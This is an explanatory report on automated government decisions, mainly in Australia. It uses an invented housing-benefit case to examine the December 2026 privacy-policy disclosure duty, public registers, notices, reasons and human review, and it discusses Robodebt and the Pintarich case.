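# Human review of automated government decisions: what disclosure alone does and does not satisfy

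## What counts as an automated government decision

An automated government decision is a decision about a person that a public agency makes entirely by computer program, or that an official signs but a program's output largely determines. Such decisions predate the current interest in artificial intelligence; Australian social security law has allowed computer programs to make decisions since 2001. *Use of automated decision-making by government* (Attorney-General's Department, 2024) identifies 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automation, in fields such as migration, aged care and veterans' entitlements. Most of the programs are simple, and a typical one calculates a rate of payment from a formula in the statute.

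Outsiders often cannot tell which agencies automate decisions. For *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which regulates privacy and freedom of information, read the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only 17% disclosed automated decisions in the information the Act requires them to publish. For 74%, the OAIC could not establish from that information or from outside sources whether they automated anything.

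This report covers consequential decisions, which materially affect a person's rights, income, care, status or access to services. Some laws call them "significant" or "high-impact". Plenty of automation falls outside this definition, such as a program that sorts a minister's incoming letters.

### An invented case: Dana Reid's housing benefit

Dana Reid, a hypothetical care home worker, receives $210 a week in housing benefit. The benefit stops when a claimant earns more than $700 a week, and the law requires the agency to count earnings in the weeks the claimant earned them. Reid normally earns $520 a week. In March her employer pays her the usual $2,080 for four weeks, plus $1,560 in back pay covering thirteen weeks. The employer's payroll software reports only the total, $3,640, to the tax office and records it as pay for the current four weeks.

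That night the housing agency's program collects the record, divides by four, gets $910 a week and compares this with the limit. It then outputs a proposal to stop the benefit from Monday. The proposal is wrong. Spread over thirteen weeks, the back pay comes to $120 a week, so Reid earned $640 a week and still qualifies.

In the morning an official opens a list of proposals. The screen shows Reid's name, $910 and a button marked "confirm". The payroll record is in another system, which the official cannot open. The official confirms, and Reid gets a letter saying that her income is above the limit and that she may appeal within 28 days. She sends in her payslips. Eleven weeks later a second official restores the benefit and pays her the missing $2,310, but by then she has fallen behind on her rent.

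Disclosure and human checking could each have entered at any stage:

| Stage | What the agency can tell people | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Income record arrives | That it takes payroll data from the tax office | Whether Reid agrees with the figure |
| Program applies the rule | The rule, in plain language or in full | Whether the code gives the lawful answer in test cases |
| Program proposes to stop the benefit | That a program produced the proposal | Whether the case is unusual enough to need an official |
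| Official signs off | What the official looks at | The payslips, with power to reject the proposal |
| Letter goes out | The figure, its source and the sum | Whether the explanation fits the file |
| Reid appeals | How to appeal, and by when | The whole decision afresh |

The mistake was easiest to catch in the income record. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, advises agencies that use third-party data to consider letting people dispute it. It also warns that when a system fills in fields from older records, flawed data can pass through without any officer examining it.

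### Fixed rules, statistical models and generative AI

Reid's agency uses a fixed-rule program that proposes a stop if income exceeds the limit. Bad data or code that misstates the law can still cause errors, and the program will make the same error for everyone in the same position. But anyone with access can trace the $910 back to one number, one date range and one division.

Developers use machine learning to fit a statistical model to past cases, instead of writing rules for it to follow. The model finds patterns associated with a given outcome. The Attorney-General's Department gives the example of a payment for a "charitable purpose", where a model would infer from earlier applications and decisions whether a new application qualifies. A model can consider more factors than a list of rules can, but it can also reproduce bias in its data, and even its programmers may be unable to explain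 a particular result.

If Reid's agency had used a model, it might have produced a score, such as an 82% chance that her claim contained an error. Nobody could use her payslips to show that the 82% was wrong, as they could with the $910. One can only test such a score against many finished cases. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), for example, introduced an algorithm that profiles housing benefit claimants and flags some as high risk, after which the local council reviews their claims. In the pilot, two out of three flagged claimants were receiving the wrong amount, according to *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. The group then obtained the figures for three years of real use, and The Guardian reported that two-thirds of the claims flagged in that period were legitimate. It also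 reported that more than 200,000 people had wrongly faced investigation and that about £4.4 million had been spent on checks that saved no money.

Generative AI, which produces text in response to a prompt, can influence a decision less visibly. The OAIC's consultation paper *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026) describes a hypothetical aged-care insurance agency whose staff use a chatbot to summarise applicants' profiles and recommend who is eligible, while a human always makes the final decision. In Reid's case, a chatbot might write that her earnings exceed the limit and recommend ending the benefit. The official would then have a fluent paragraph instead of a number, but would still not have her payslip.

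### Programs that decide and programs that recommend, score or rank

Formally, Reid's program decided nothing, because an official confirmed the result. The distinction has legal consequences. Australian courts reviewing government action generally count only something final or operative as a "decision" and treat earlier conclusions as steps toward it. Many data protection laws apply their strongest rules to solely automated decisions, meaning those made with no meaningful human involvement, so an agency has a reason to describe every sign-off as human judgement.

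The Attorney-General's Department lists a range of arrangements that could all be described as "a human decides". At one end, a computer extracts data without analysing it, and an official does all the analysis. In the middle, the computer proposes a decision and the official analyses its work before signing. At the other end, the computer recommends a decision and the official agrees without significant analysis, as Reid's official did. This last kind of step is a nominal review, meaning that it exists on paper but cannot change the result, or in practice does not. The department accepts that some automated steps influence the outcome so much that they may need the same safeguards as a program that makes the final decision.

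Australia's new disclosure duty, which takes effect on 10 December 2026, largely avoids the question of whether a person or a program made the decision. It applies when an organisation has arranged for a program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one, when the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests, and when the program uses that person's information. The OAIC's paper uses an ordinary spreadsheet to show that the same software can fall inside or outside the duty, depending on how much the decision relies on it. If a formula scores callers to a domestic violence hotline, and the score is a key factor in whom staff attend to first, the duty applies. If the formula only works out an age from a date of birth, it does not.

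On 30 September 2026, the OAIC followed up with *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making*. *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026), by the law firm Carroll & O'Dea, summarises the OAIC's final guidance as generally applying the duty to machine-learning and generative-AI outputs in significant decisions unless humans exercise extensive oversight and control. Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026) notes that the regulator ordinarily expects decisions about eligibility for housing assistance to count, so Reid's agency would have to disclose its program.

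Scores and flags affect the outcome less directly than a proposal to stop a payment. The DWP's algorithm only selects claims for review, and a council makes the decision. This may make little difference to the claimant. The Independent's *Council threatens to evict woman after wrongly axing housing benefit* linked a council's mistake in the case of a 40-year-old mother to the DWP's algorithm.

### Telling people, and checking results

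People use "transparency" for three things, and Reid could have received any one of them without the others. Public disclosure is a general statement on the agency's website that it uses a program, on what data and for which decisions. Notice goes to the individual, before the decision or along with it. The Attorney-General's Department points out that someone may not know about a program even when the information is public, because few people consult legislation or agency websites. It also says that if agencies sent notices about every routine decision, people would soon stop reading them.

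Reasons explain to one person why their case was decided as it was. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide sets a fairly high standard, under which a statement of reasons would typically contain the decision, findings on the important facts with an assessment of the evidence, the reason for choosing this outcome over the alternatives, the legal power to make the decision, and the ways to challenge it. A printout of the result is not enough. Reid's letter gave her the result and a route of appeal. One more sentence, stating that the agency had treated $3,640 as pay for four weeks in March, would have let her see the error when she read the letter.

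A person can check a program's result before or after it takes effect. In a review before effect, the person can override the result, that is, replace it with a different one. For particularly sensitive decisions, the Attorney-General's Department raises the option of letting the program make only favourable decisions and sending every potentially adverse one to an official. The department objects that this adds cost and delay for no benefit where the law leaves no discretion and referral would not change the outcome. Reid's case shows that referral can change the outcome even when the law leaves no discretion. The agency applied the law on her benefit to a false fact, and an official with her payslips would have reached a different answer.

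Review after effect means reconsideration or appeal once the agency has applied the decision. In Australia, an officer in the same agency, usually a more senior one, may reconsider the case, and the Administrative Review Tribunal may then decide it independently. The affected person normally has to request review. The department concedes that considerable harm can occur before complaints and appeals stop it, as happened under Robodebt, Australia's unlawful automated welfare-debt scheme. Reid won her appeal in full but went eleven weeks without the money.

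### Three standards for the same agency

Whether Reid's agency did its job depends on what it wants to claim. Legal compliance means meeting specific legal duties, such as publishing a notice. Operational defensibility means the agency can show that it finds, corrects and explains its wrong decisions. Political defensibility means it can justify the system to parliament, ombudsmen, the press and the people affected.

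Suppose the agency is Australian and has statutory authority to automate. Its privacy policy lists payroll data among the personal information its programs use, and ending housing benefit among the decisions they help to make. This meets the new federal disclosure duty. According to the OAIC, that duty gives people no right to contest a decision or request information, and does not require agencies to notify anyone. By contrast, public bodies under Western Australia's privacy statute have had to notify people of significant automated decisions since 1 July 2026, explain the process on request and let them ask for human intervention. The federal duty requires none of this from Reid's agency, and appeals exist to correct a factual mistake about one claimant. Repeated mistakes would weaken the agency's legal position, because privacy law separately requires reasonable steps to keep data accurate.

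The agency's managers already cannot say how many of last month's stopped benefits were stopped wrongly. Officials confirm nearly every decision, which might mean that the program works well or that nobody can see the payslips. Successful appeals reveal some errors, but only for claimants who appealed. Restoring Reid's benefit did not fix the payroll field, so the next claimant with back pay will lose the benefit in the same way.

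The agency lacks three safeguards described in the Ombudsman's guide: a record of each decision path that users cannot alter, monitoring that draws on complaints, and a plan, written before the system starts, for finding and repairing errors on a large scale. Publishing the rules would not provide them. The guide states that disclosure does not establish whether the code implements the rules correctly, and in Reid's case even correct code would have produced the same wrong answer from the same record.

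Once a journalist finds Reid, a minister has to explain why a care worker lost her rent money over wages her employer had owed her for months. Pointing to the privacy policy does little to explain that. The Ombudsman's guide asks agencies to show, in non-technical terms, that a decision was legal and fair and "can be perceived to be fair". It also advises against automating decisions where doing so would significantly undermine public confidence. The mother in The Independent's report complained, "You're being dealt with like you're not human."

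Better operations would help with the minister's problem but might not end it. The agency could correct the payroll field, test its results every month and catch almost every error before a letter went out. Some tenants would still object to a government that screens their wages every night because they need help with the rent, and high accuracy does not address that objection.

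## What disclosure duties require and what they settle

Reid's agency could tell people about its program in its privacy policy, on a public register, in a notice to Reid or in the reasons for her result. Australia's new federal duty covers only the privacy policy, so the agency can comply and still send Reid the letter she received.

### The privacy policy

A privacy policy describes what personal information an organisation holds and what the organisation does with it. Under the OAIC's *APP Guidelines* (2025), an Australian organisation must take reasonable steps to provide its policy free of charge and in the form a person requests. Few benefit claimants will read the policy before something goes wrong. Its more careful readers are likely to be lawyers, advocates, journalists and the regulator.

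The new duty consists of three additions to the Australian Privacy Principles (APPs), the general rules that bind federal agencies and businesses with an annual turnover above $3 million. APP 1.7 sets the test for whether an organisation must disclose a program, APP 1.8 lists what to disclose, and APP 1.9 gives examples of the decisions that count. The duty applies to decisions made from 10 December 2026, even if the organisation collected the information earlier, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*.

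A program must meet all three parts of the test. The first concerns what the agency has "arranged for" the program to do, which the OAIC reads broadly. Under its guidance, as summarised in Piper Alderman's *When The Machine Decides* (2026), an employer meets this part if it merely permits staff to use an AI chat tool to draft the performance assessments that determine promotions. Hiring an outside company to run the software does not remove the duty.

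Under the second part, the OAIC treats an effect on someone's rights or interests as "significant" if it is more than trivial and could considerably influence their circumstances. This depends on the person's situation, so an effect that is trivial for most people may be significant for a child or someone with a disability. Refusing or failing to act counts as a decision, and decisions in a person's favour are covered too. APP 1.9 itself mentions statutory benefits, so the case for including housing benefit does not depend on the OAIC's guidance.

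Finally, the program must use personal information about the individual. Reid's payroll record settles that.

### "Substantially and directly related"

Most disputes are likely to concern programs that help a person decide. According to Johnson Winter Slattery (2025), the government's explanatory memorandum to the bill treats a program's contribution as "substantial" when it is a key factor in facilitating a human's decision, and as "direct" when it has a direct connection to that decision. The OAIC's guidance of 30 September 2026 takes the same approach and adds factors to weigh. These include how heavily the decision-maker relies on the output, whether a person can override it and how likely they are to do so, and whether the output is advice or in effect a ruling. The OAIC also considers how well the decision-maker can see what the program did and why, how complex the program is, and how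 closely the organisation has built it into the work.

Reid's official could see only the $910 and relied on the output completely. The program is simple, which counts slightly the other way, but it clearly had more than a minor influence on what happened to Reid.

Even if the agency gave officials the payslips and they rejected one proposal in five, the disclosure duty would probably still apply, because the program would still choose which claims they looked at and supply the figure they started from. The law firm HopgoodGanim's briefing *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* gives the example of an AI tool that assesses employees and recommends annual bonuses. The tool may fall within the duty even if a manager approves the final amounts. Extensive human oversight can sometimes take a program outside the duty, but the OAIC advises organisations that are unsure to disclose.

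This guidance is not strictly binding, and a court could read the words more narrowly.

The duty does not require human review, before or after a decision takes effect. HopgoodGanim notes that the changes neither prohibit automated decisions nor create a general right to human review. An agency could let a program stop benefits every night with no official involved and still comply with APP 1.7 to 1.9, provided its policy described this accurately. Adding an official who presses "confirm" would change only the heading under which the policy must describe the decision. By contrast, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may not apply if a human genuinely makes the decision.

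### What the policy must contain

APP 1.8 requires three descriptions:

- the kinds of personal information that the programs use
- the kinds of decisions that programs make on their own
- the kinds of decisions in which a program does something substantially and directly related to the outcome.

The word "kinds" lets an agency group similar decisions together, as long as a reasonable person would still learn something from the description. According to Piper Alderman, the OAIC wants organisations to avoid overwhelming readers with technical detail, make it easy to ask for more, and present the information in a way that allows a review of the decision. Sensitive data, such as health records or face scans, need a clear mention. HopgoodGanim adds that organisations generally do not have to publish source code or the precise workings of an algorithm. But according to Legal 500, a blanket line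 such as "We may use AI when delivering our services" is unlikely to be enough.

Organisations may also leave out commercially confidential information if its release could harm their commercial interests, but not if it would merely embarrass them. This exception could matter to an agency that buys its software, since the supplier may regard the method as a trade secret. The housing agency could withhold little on this ground, because the $700 limit is in the statute.

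A deficient policy may lead to civil penalties, according to Legal 500. The reforms also include two lighter tools, according to Johnson Winter Slattery: infringement notices, which impose a fine without a court case, and compliance notices, which order an organisation to fix the problem. All of these apply to faults in the policy, so an agency with an accurate policy faces none of them under this duty for getting the $910 wrong.

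### A draft entry for the housing agency

The agency could publish the following:

> **Computer programs and your housing benefit**
>
> We use a computer program to check whether people who receive housing benefit still qualify. Every night it collects your name, your employer's name, your pay and your pay dates from the tax office, and compares your pay with the legal limit. If your pay is within the limit, the program automatically leaves your benefit unchanged, and no official looks at your case. If your pay is above the limit, the program proposes that we stop your benefit, and an official confirms the proposal before we stop your payments. You can contact us to ask what information we hold about you, to correct it, or to find out how to have a decision reviewed.

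Failing to act counts as a decision, and a decision can count even when it benefits the person. A program that keeps paying someone without any official seeing the case is therefore arguably making decisions without human involvement. Many agencies would overlook the second paragraph because nothing seems to happen to people whose benefit continues.

The wording of the third paragraph also matters. "An official confirms the proposal" describes what happens at this agency. "An official carefully considers every case" would be false, and "An official makes the final decision" would be formally true but would mislead most readers.

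The entry settles the first two questions below and leaves the others open:

| Question | Does the entry settle it? |
|---|---|
| Has the agency met APP 1.7 to 1.9? | Yes, as long as the entry stays accurate |
| Can the public find out that a program checks claims, and on what data? | Yes, in general terms |
| Does the law allow the agency to decide this way? | No. That depends on the statute behind the benefit |
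| Was $910 the right figure for Reid? | No. Only her payslips can show that |
| Does Reid know why her benefit stopped? | No. The entry is the same for every claimant |
| Can she challenge the decision? | No. It tells her whom to ask, but her right of appeal comes from other law |

The last row shows where the entry helps a claimant most. Allens' *Automated decision making transparency* (2026) reports the OAIC's view that the federal duty should equip people to use existing rights of access and review under other laws, such as anti-discrimination and administrative law. Someone who reads the entry learns that the agency holds payroll data, and can then ask to see and correct it under separate privacy principles.

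### Public registers

Even this short entry requires the agency to know what its programs do. Legal 500 advises organisations to start with an internal inventory, recording for each system the decision it supports, the personal information it uses, the type of output, the extent of human intervention, the supplier and the person accountable. Much of this never appears in the privacy policy. A public register lets journalists, researchers, members of parliament and others use this kind of record to compare systems and agencies.

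Britain keeps a register under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Each record has a short summary in plain language and a longer part that covers who is responsible for the tool, what data it uses, how it contributes to the decision, what people review, how to appeal and what risks the department has assessed. This is far more than APP 1.8 requires. The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in February 2024, but the register held only 33 records by January 2025. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised this in its March 2025 report *Use of AI in Government*.

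The standard is government policy, so no statute penalises a department that fails to publish. Departments can claim exemptions, and the requirement does not cover local councils. In housing benefit, it therefore covers the DWP but not the councils that act on its flags. A reader who finds no record for a program cannot tell whether the program does not exist, is exempt, or has not been written up yet.

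Australia has no federal register of this kind. In a report called *Computer Says No*, the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research organisation, called on 5 November 2026 for a public list of automated systems, compulsory audits and an independent oversight body, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026). The closest equivalent is the Information Publication Scheme under the Freedom of Information Act 1982, which requires agencies to publish their decision-making powers and their "operational information", meaning the rules, practices and other material that help them make decisions affecting the public.

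In October 2025, the OAIC checked 23 agencies to see how well this works for automated decisions. It started from 64 statutes that let officials use computer programs to make decisions. It then read the agencies' websites, AI transparency statements and publication plans, and ran keyword searches. The standard was modest, requiring only that a member of the public could find out, with relatively simple searches, whether an agency automated decisions. The OAIC did not ask the agencies any questions. Where an agency disclosed nothing, it looked for outside evidence in places such as media articles and independent reviews.

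All 23 agencies had published some information under the scheme. Four (17%) disclosed automated decisions, nine (39%) referred to automation without confirming that they used it, and ten (43%) did not mention it. None had published a policy or guidelines on automated decisions. The four that disclosed them were unclear about how they used automation, and the OAIC gave no agency its top rating. The OAIC did not name the agencies, but IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* identifies the four as the Australian Taxation Office, Services Australia, the Department of Veterans' Affairs and the health department.

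The 17% is a share of the agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions, and some of those may never have used it. The OAIC found outside evidence of automation at only two agencies besides the four that disclosed it, so four of the six that appeared to automate had told the public. That probably overstates the disclosure rate, because the search could find only programs that somebody had already written about. A review of websites cannot show the true rate, so the OAIC would have had to ask the agencies.

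One of its case studies shows how an agency can be accurate and still leave the public uninformed. A regulator's AI transparency statement ruled out any use of AI without human oversight, but the official explanation of the relevant legal instrument confirmed that the regulator used a program to calculate fees in its online portal. Both statements could be true because a fee calculator need not be AI. An article on Mondaq points out that the federal requirement for transparency statements concerns AI, while the OAIC's recommendations cover all automated decisions. The housing agency's fixed-rule program could be missing from an AI statement for the same reason.

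The recommendations would bring the scheme closer to a register. Agencies would publish the statute that authorises automation, whether they use it, the types of program involved ("from simple calculators to machine learning"), a list of the decisions with easily understood examples, and their policies on when and how to automate. The OAIC plans to amend its freedom of information guidelines to treat automated decision-making expressly as operational information.

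Publishing a rule or practice under this Act has a legal effect that publishing a privacy policy does not. Section 10 protects people from being disadvantaged by an unpublished rule or practice if knowing about it would have let them lawfully avoid the disadvantage. Suppose the housing agency never published its practice of dividing a payroll total by the number of weeks in the pay period. Reid could argue that, had she known, she would have sent in her payslips as soon as the back pay arrived. If the agency had published the practice, she could not make that argument, even though the calculation would still be wrong.

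### Notice to the person

Reid is not going to search a register, but a notice will reach her anyway. If she knows that a program stopped her benefit using tax office data, she can ask where the $910 figure came from, instead of assuming that an official looked at her circumstances and judged her too well off. If the notice comes before the stop takes effect, she can send the payslips while she is still receiving the benefit.

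Laws that require notice often apply to fewer decisions than Australia's disclosure duty does. Quebec's rules cover both businesses and public bodies. An organisation there must notify a person when it has made a decision about them "exclusively through automated processing", according to Blakes (2026), a Canadian law firm's newsletter. The rule covers even trivial decisions. On request, the organisation must also tell the person what information it used, correct that information if necessary, explain the reasons and main factors, and let the person give their side to someone who can review the decision.

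Reid's position depends more on which law applies than on what the program did. Quebec requires much more than a line in a privacy policy, but a housing agency there could argue that it owed Reid none of this because an official confirmed the proposal, so the processing was not exclusively automated. In Australia, the official's confirmation would not exempt the agency from the federal duty, but that duty entitles Reid to very little.

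Australia may go further. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require federal agencies to notify people of automated decisions, explain the basis for them and guarantee a right to ask for review. Tin Tức reported in early November that the House of Representatives was still considering it. The Attorney-General's Department was preparing its own general framework but had not said when it would publish a draft.

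### Reasons for one result

The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled on how much an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company, had found the customer's finances inadequate. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide it. The company resisted, relying partly on trade secrecy, and a Viennese court referred the dispute to the Court of Justice.

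In its judgment of 27 February 2025 (case C-203/22), the Court held that the customer had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to the customer's data to reach that result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not use either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result.

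For Reid, this would add one sentence to the explanation of the $3,640 that was missing from her letter: "If your pay for the four weeks had been $2,800 or less, we would not have stopped your benefit."

The Court ruled that national law cannot exclude access as a general rule to protect trade secrets. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. A government agency that bought its program from a supplier could not simply tell a claimant that the method was confidential.

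The ruling has limits. The right applies only to the solely automated decisions that Article 22 covers, so an agency may try to avoid it by pointing to an official's signature. The customer also has to ask for an explanation, and that explanation can be accurate even when the decision is bad. If Reid's agency had relied on a statistical model's 82% score, it could truthfully tell her that the score would fall to 40% if she had lived at the same address for two more years. She would understand the score better but still not know whether her claim contained an error.

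### What disclosure makes possible

The OAIC consultation paper cites the OAIC's own research, in which 89% of Australians thought they should have a right to know when an automated decision that could affect them uses their personal information. In the same research, 86% wanted the government to report publicly on technology that informs its decisions. Most of them will probably never open a privacy policy, but the case for disclosure does not depend on their doing so, because a few determined readers can find faults on behalf of everyone else.

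Big Brother Watch could ask the DWP how its housing benefit algorithm had performed over three years because it knew the algorithm existed. Without that request, the public would still have had only the flattering results of the pilot. Legal challenges also depend on people knowing that a system exists. In 2020 the British Home Office stopped using a tool that sorted visa applicants by risk, partly based on nationality, after two campaign groups, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, learned of it and started a legal challenge.

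Published statements also allow outsiders to hold an agency to its earlier words. *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner*, a page on the APS AI Tracker website, which saves successive versions of agencies' AI statements, records changes to the regulator's own statement. Until October 2026 the OAIC stated that it did not use AI for any of its functions. On 23 October the tracker recorded a rewrite that disclosed uses such as summarising documents and sorting data. The new version includes a commitment not to use AI to make statutory or administrative decisions. It omits an earlier promise to carry out thorough risk assessments if the OAIC adopted AI, and a person who read only the current version would not know about that promise. The new version also had "XXXXX" in place of the date of the last update. A language model writes the tracker's summaries of changes, but anyone can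 check them against the statements.

Disclosure matters most for review after a decision has taken effect, because that review usually starts with the affected person, who must at least suspect that a calculation was made before appealing against it. The OAIC argues that people who lack background knowledge of how an agency decides can only take the result "at face value", and that the result is then not really contestable. The Royal Commission into Robodebt recommended both clear routes to review and plain-language explanations on departments' websites, as IDM notes. Each would be much weaker without the other, because a right of appeal is of little use to people who do not know what went wrong, and an explanation changes nothing if no one has the power to act on a complaint.

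Writing the disclosure can also help before anyone reads it. To describe its decisions accurately, an agency has to find out which spreadsheets and purchased tools influence them and ask whether officials examine the resulting proposals or just approve them, and the answers will be new to some managers.

How useful disclosure is depends on details that the duty leaves to the agency. According to the draft entry, the program compares pay with the legal limit. One more sentence would let some readers find an error in the calculation: "We divide the total your employer reports by the number of weeks in the pay period." Few tenants would notice the problem, but an adviser at a tenants' organisation who had dealt with back pay would see that the result is wrong for every claimant whose employer pays arrears, and could tell the agency before it stopped anyone's benefit. APP 1.8 does not clearly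 require that sentence, and an agency can probably comply without it.

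## Why a disclosed decision can still be unlawful

Suppose the housing agency adds that sentence to its privacy policy and explains that it divides each employer's total by the number of weeks in the pay period. Benefit law still requires it to count earnings in the weeks the claimant earned them. The agency would have accurately described an unlawful practice, and a tenant's lawyer could quote the description in court.

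Administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers, is separate from privacy law. The Attorney-General's Department points out that administrative law sets the same requirements whether a person or a program decides. A decision that breaches them may be invalid. Four requirements matter most here. The agency needs legal power to decide by computer. It has to apply the statute correctly, on evidence that supports its findings. If the statute leaves a choice to an official, a person has to make that choice. The decision-maker also has to consider any personal circumstances the statute makes relevant.

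### Legal power to decide by computer

Australian statutes usually give a power to an office holder, such as the Secretary who heads a department, and the Secretary then authorises staff to use it. Lawyers disagree about whether a program can be authorised in the same way, so Parliament has added clauses that deal with programs directly. A typical example, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, lets the Secretary use computer programs for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions under social security law, and treats a program's decision as the Secretary's own.

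The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, advises agencies in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) that they need express authority of this kind whenever a system itself makes a decision under legislation. Agencies must also nominate someone, by position, as responsible for the decisions, usually a minister or the head of the agency. That person will probably never see an individual case, so the nomination establishes who is accountable for a decision but does not add a check on it.

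Jobberns and Guihot (2024), in *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*, found 35 pieces of federal legislation with such clauses and read the speeches and explanatory memoranda behind them. Most had passed with little or no debate. Section 6A was introduced in a bill about recovering overpaid benefits, and nobody discussed it in the second reading speeches or in the Senate. The study did not cover parliamentary committees, which also examine bills, so it may understate the scrutiny. The clauses are broad enough, on their face, to cover decisions that call for judgement as well as calculations.

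Disclosure requirements do not change the rest of the statute. Section 6A treats the program's decisions as the Secretary's own, so they can be unlawful just as decisions made by hand can.

### Whether a computer-generated letter is a decision

Without such a clause, a court may find that a computer's output is not a decision. Joseph Pintarich, a taxpayer who had filed four years of returns late, owed the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) $1,156,787.72 in November 2014. About $335,000 of this was interest, and his accountant asked the ATO to waive all of it. An officer discussed the request with both of them and then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The officer never read the letter that the system produced and sent. The ATO agreed in the letter to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a sum "inclusive of" estimated interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money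 from a bank and paid on time. In May 2016 the ATO waived only a very small part of the interest.

Pintarich argued that the letter had already waived the rest, and that the ATO could not decide the same thing twice. All three appeal judges agreed with him that the letter offered to clear both tax and interest with one payment. Two of them still found for the ATO. As AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) summarises their view, a decision needs a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, and mistakenly believed that only someone more senior could waive so much. Nobody else had considered the interest either.

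Justice Kerr dissented in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Kerr accepted that most decisions have involved a human mental process but said this "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Departments already make decisions in bulk without one. Kerr would have asked whether the officer's conduct was within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. An official who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it without checking has made a decision, though not the intended one. Kerr saw no difference between that letter and Pintarich's, and warned that agencies could otherwise disown their letters by pointing to what an officer had privately meant. The majority conceded that the outcome might seem unfair but thought such cases unlikely to arise often. Kerr doubted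 that they would be rare, because officials and programs increasingly work together.

On 17 October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018), so the majority's view stands. The ATO has since adopted that view. Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich* reports its position that waiving interest requires both a mental process and communication of the result.

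The ruling's reach is unclear. The ATO chose not to argue that the letter was a decision made by mistake and therefore invalid, which might have produced the same result without any rule about mental processes. The case also involved no clause like section 6A. Where Parliament has enacted one, the program's output counts as a decision whether or not anyone thought about it. Without such a clause, people may be unable to rely on favourable results from an agency's computer, and may have to argue that an unfavourable result is a decision before they can challenge it. At the housing agency, no official considers the tenants whose benefit the program leaves unchanged each night. On the majority's reasoning, only a clause like section 6A could make those results decisions.

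### Robodebt

The defect in Robodebt was how the government applied the law. Centrelink, which pays Australian welfare benefits, had long compared its records with the tax office's. Before the scheme, its staff investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year and acted if the evidence supported it, according to Jobberns and Guihot. After the automated system started in July 2016, there were an estimated 783,000 cases in 2016–17.

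Recipients reported their income each fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depended on it. The tax office had annual totals. The system divided a person's annual total equally across fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported.

A hypothetical worker earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses the job and receives benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting no income. The tax office's total for the year is $26,000. The system divides this evenly over 26 fortnights and finds $1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. A second worker who earned $1,000 every fortnight and hid it while claiming benefits would produce the same figures. Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady pay, but many people on benefits do not have it.

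Centrelink's debt letters did not explain the basis of the debts, so people could not tell whether a debt was incorrect or unlawful (University of Technology Sydney, 2023). At the peak in 2017, Centrelink was issuing 20,000 notices a week, according to *Robodebt*, an Australian Greens party summary that draws on the Royal Commission's report. Recipients had to disprove the amount claimed. Some assumed that Centrelink must be right. Others objected, and in many cases Centrelink could not produce enough evidence for the debt. It reduced or cancelled at least 20,000 debts.

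The debts had no legal basis because nobody had shown that they existed. Recipients owed money only if Centrelink had overpaid them in particular fortnights, and an annual average is not evidence of what anyone earned in a particular fortnight. Administrative law requires decision-makers to rely on evidence that tends to prove their findings. A recipient's failure to reply to a letter does not supply that evidence. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful, as the Australian Government acknowledges in its response to the Royal Commission.

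Better letters would not have made the debts lawful. If Centrelink had printed the formula on every notice, welfare lawyers would probably have seen the flaw in the first week, and many people might have avoided paying. But the average would still not have proved that anyone owed a debt. Officials doing the same division by hand would have had the same problem, and Jobberns and Guihot note that the Royal Commission found fault with the instructions people had given the system. They also note that the scheme did not rely on any of the clauses that authorise computer decisions. Such a clause could have made the debts count as the Secretary's decisions, but recipients would still not have owed the money.

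Under Robodebt, the Australian government claimed $1.7 billion from 453,000 people, according to the Australian Greens. In November 2020 it agreed to settle a class action for $1.2 billion. Officials had suggested the scheme would save $1.5 billion, but the Royal Commission put its net cost to the government at $565 million. The Commission also called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the legal magazine LSJ.

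### What the Royal Commission recommended

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) has two recommendations that deal specifically with automation. Under recommendation 17.1, the government should consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. Where departments automate decisions, the people affected should have a clear path to review, departments should disclose the automation on their websites and explain in plain language how it works, and independent experts should be able to scrutinise the business rules and algorithms. Under recommendation 17.2, the government should consider creating or expanding a body to monitor and audit the technical workings of automated decisions, as well as their fairness, bias and ease of use.

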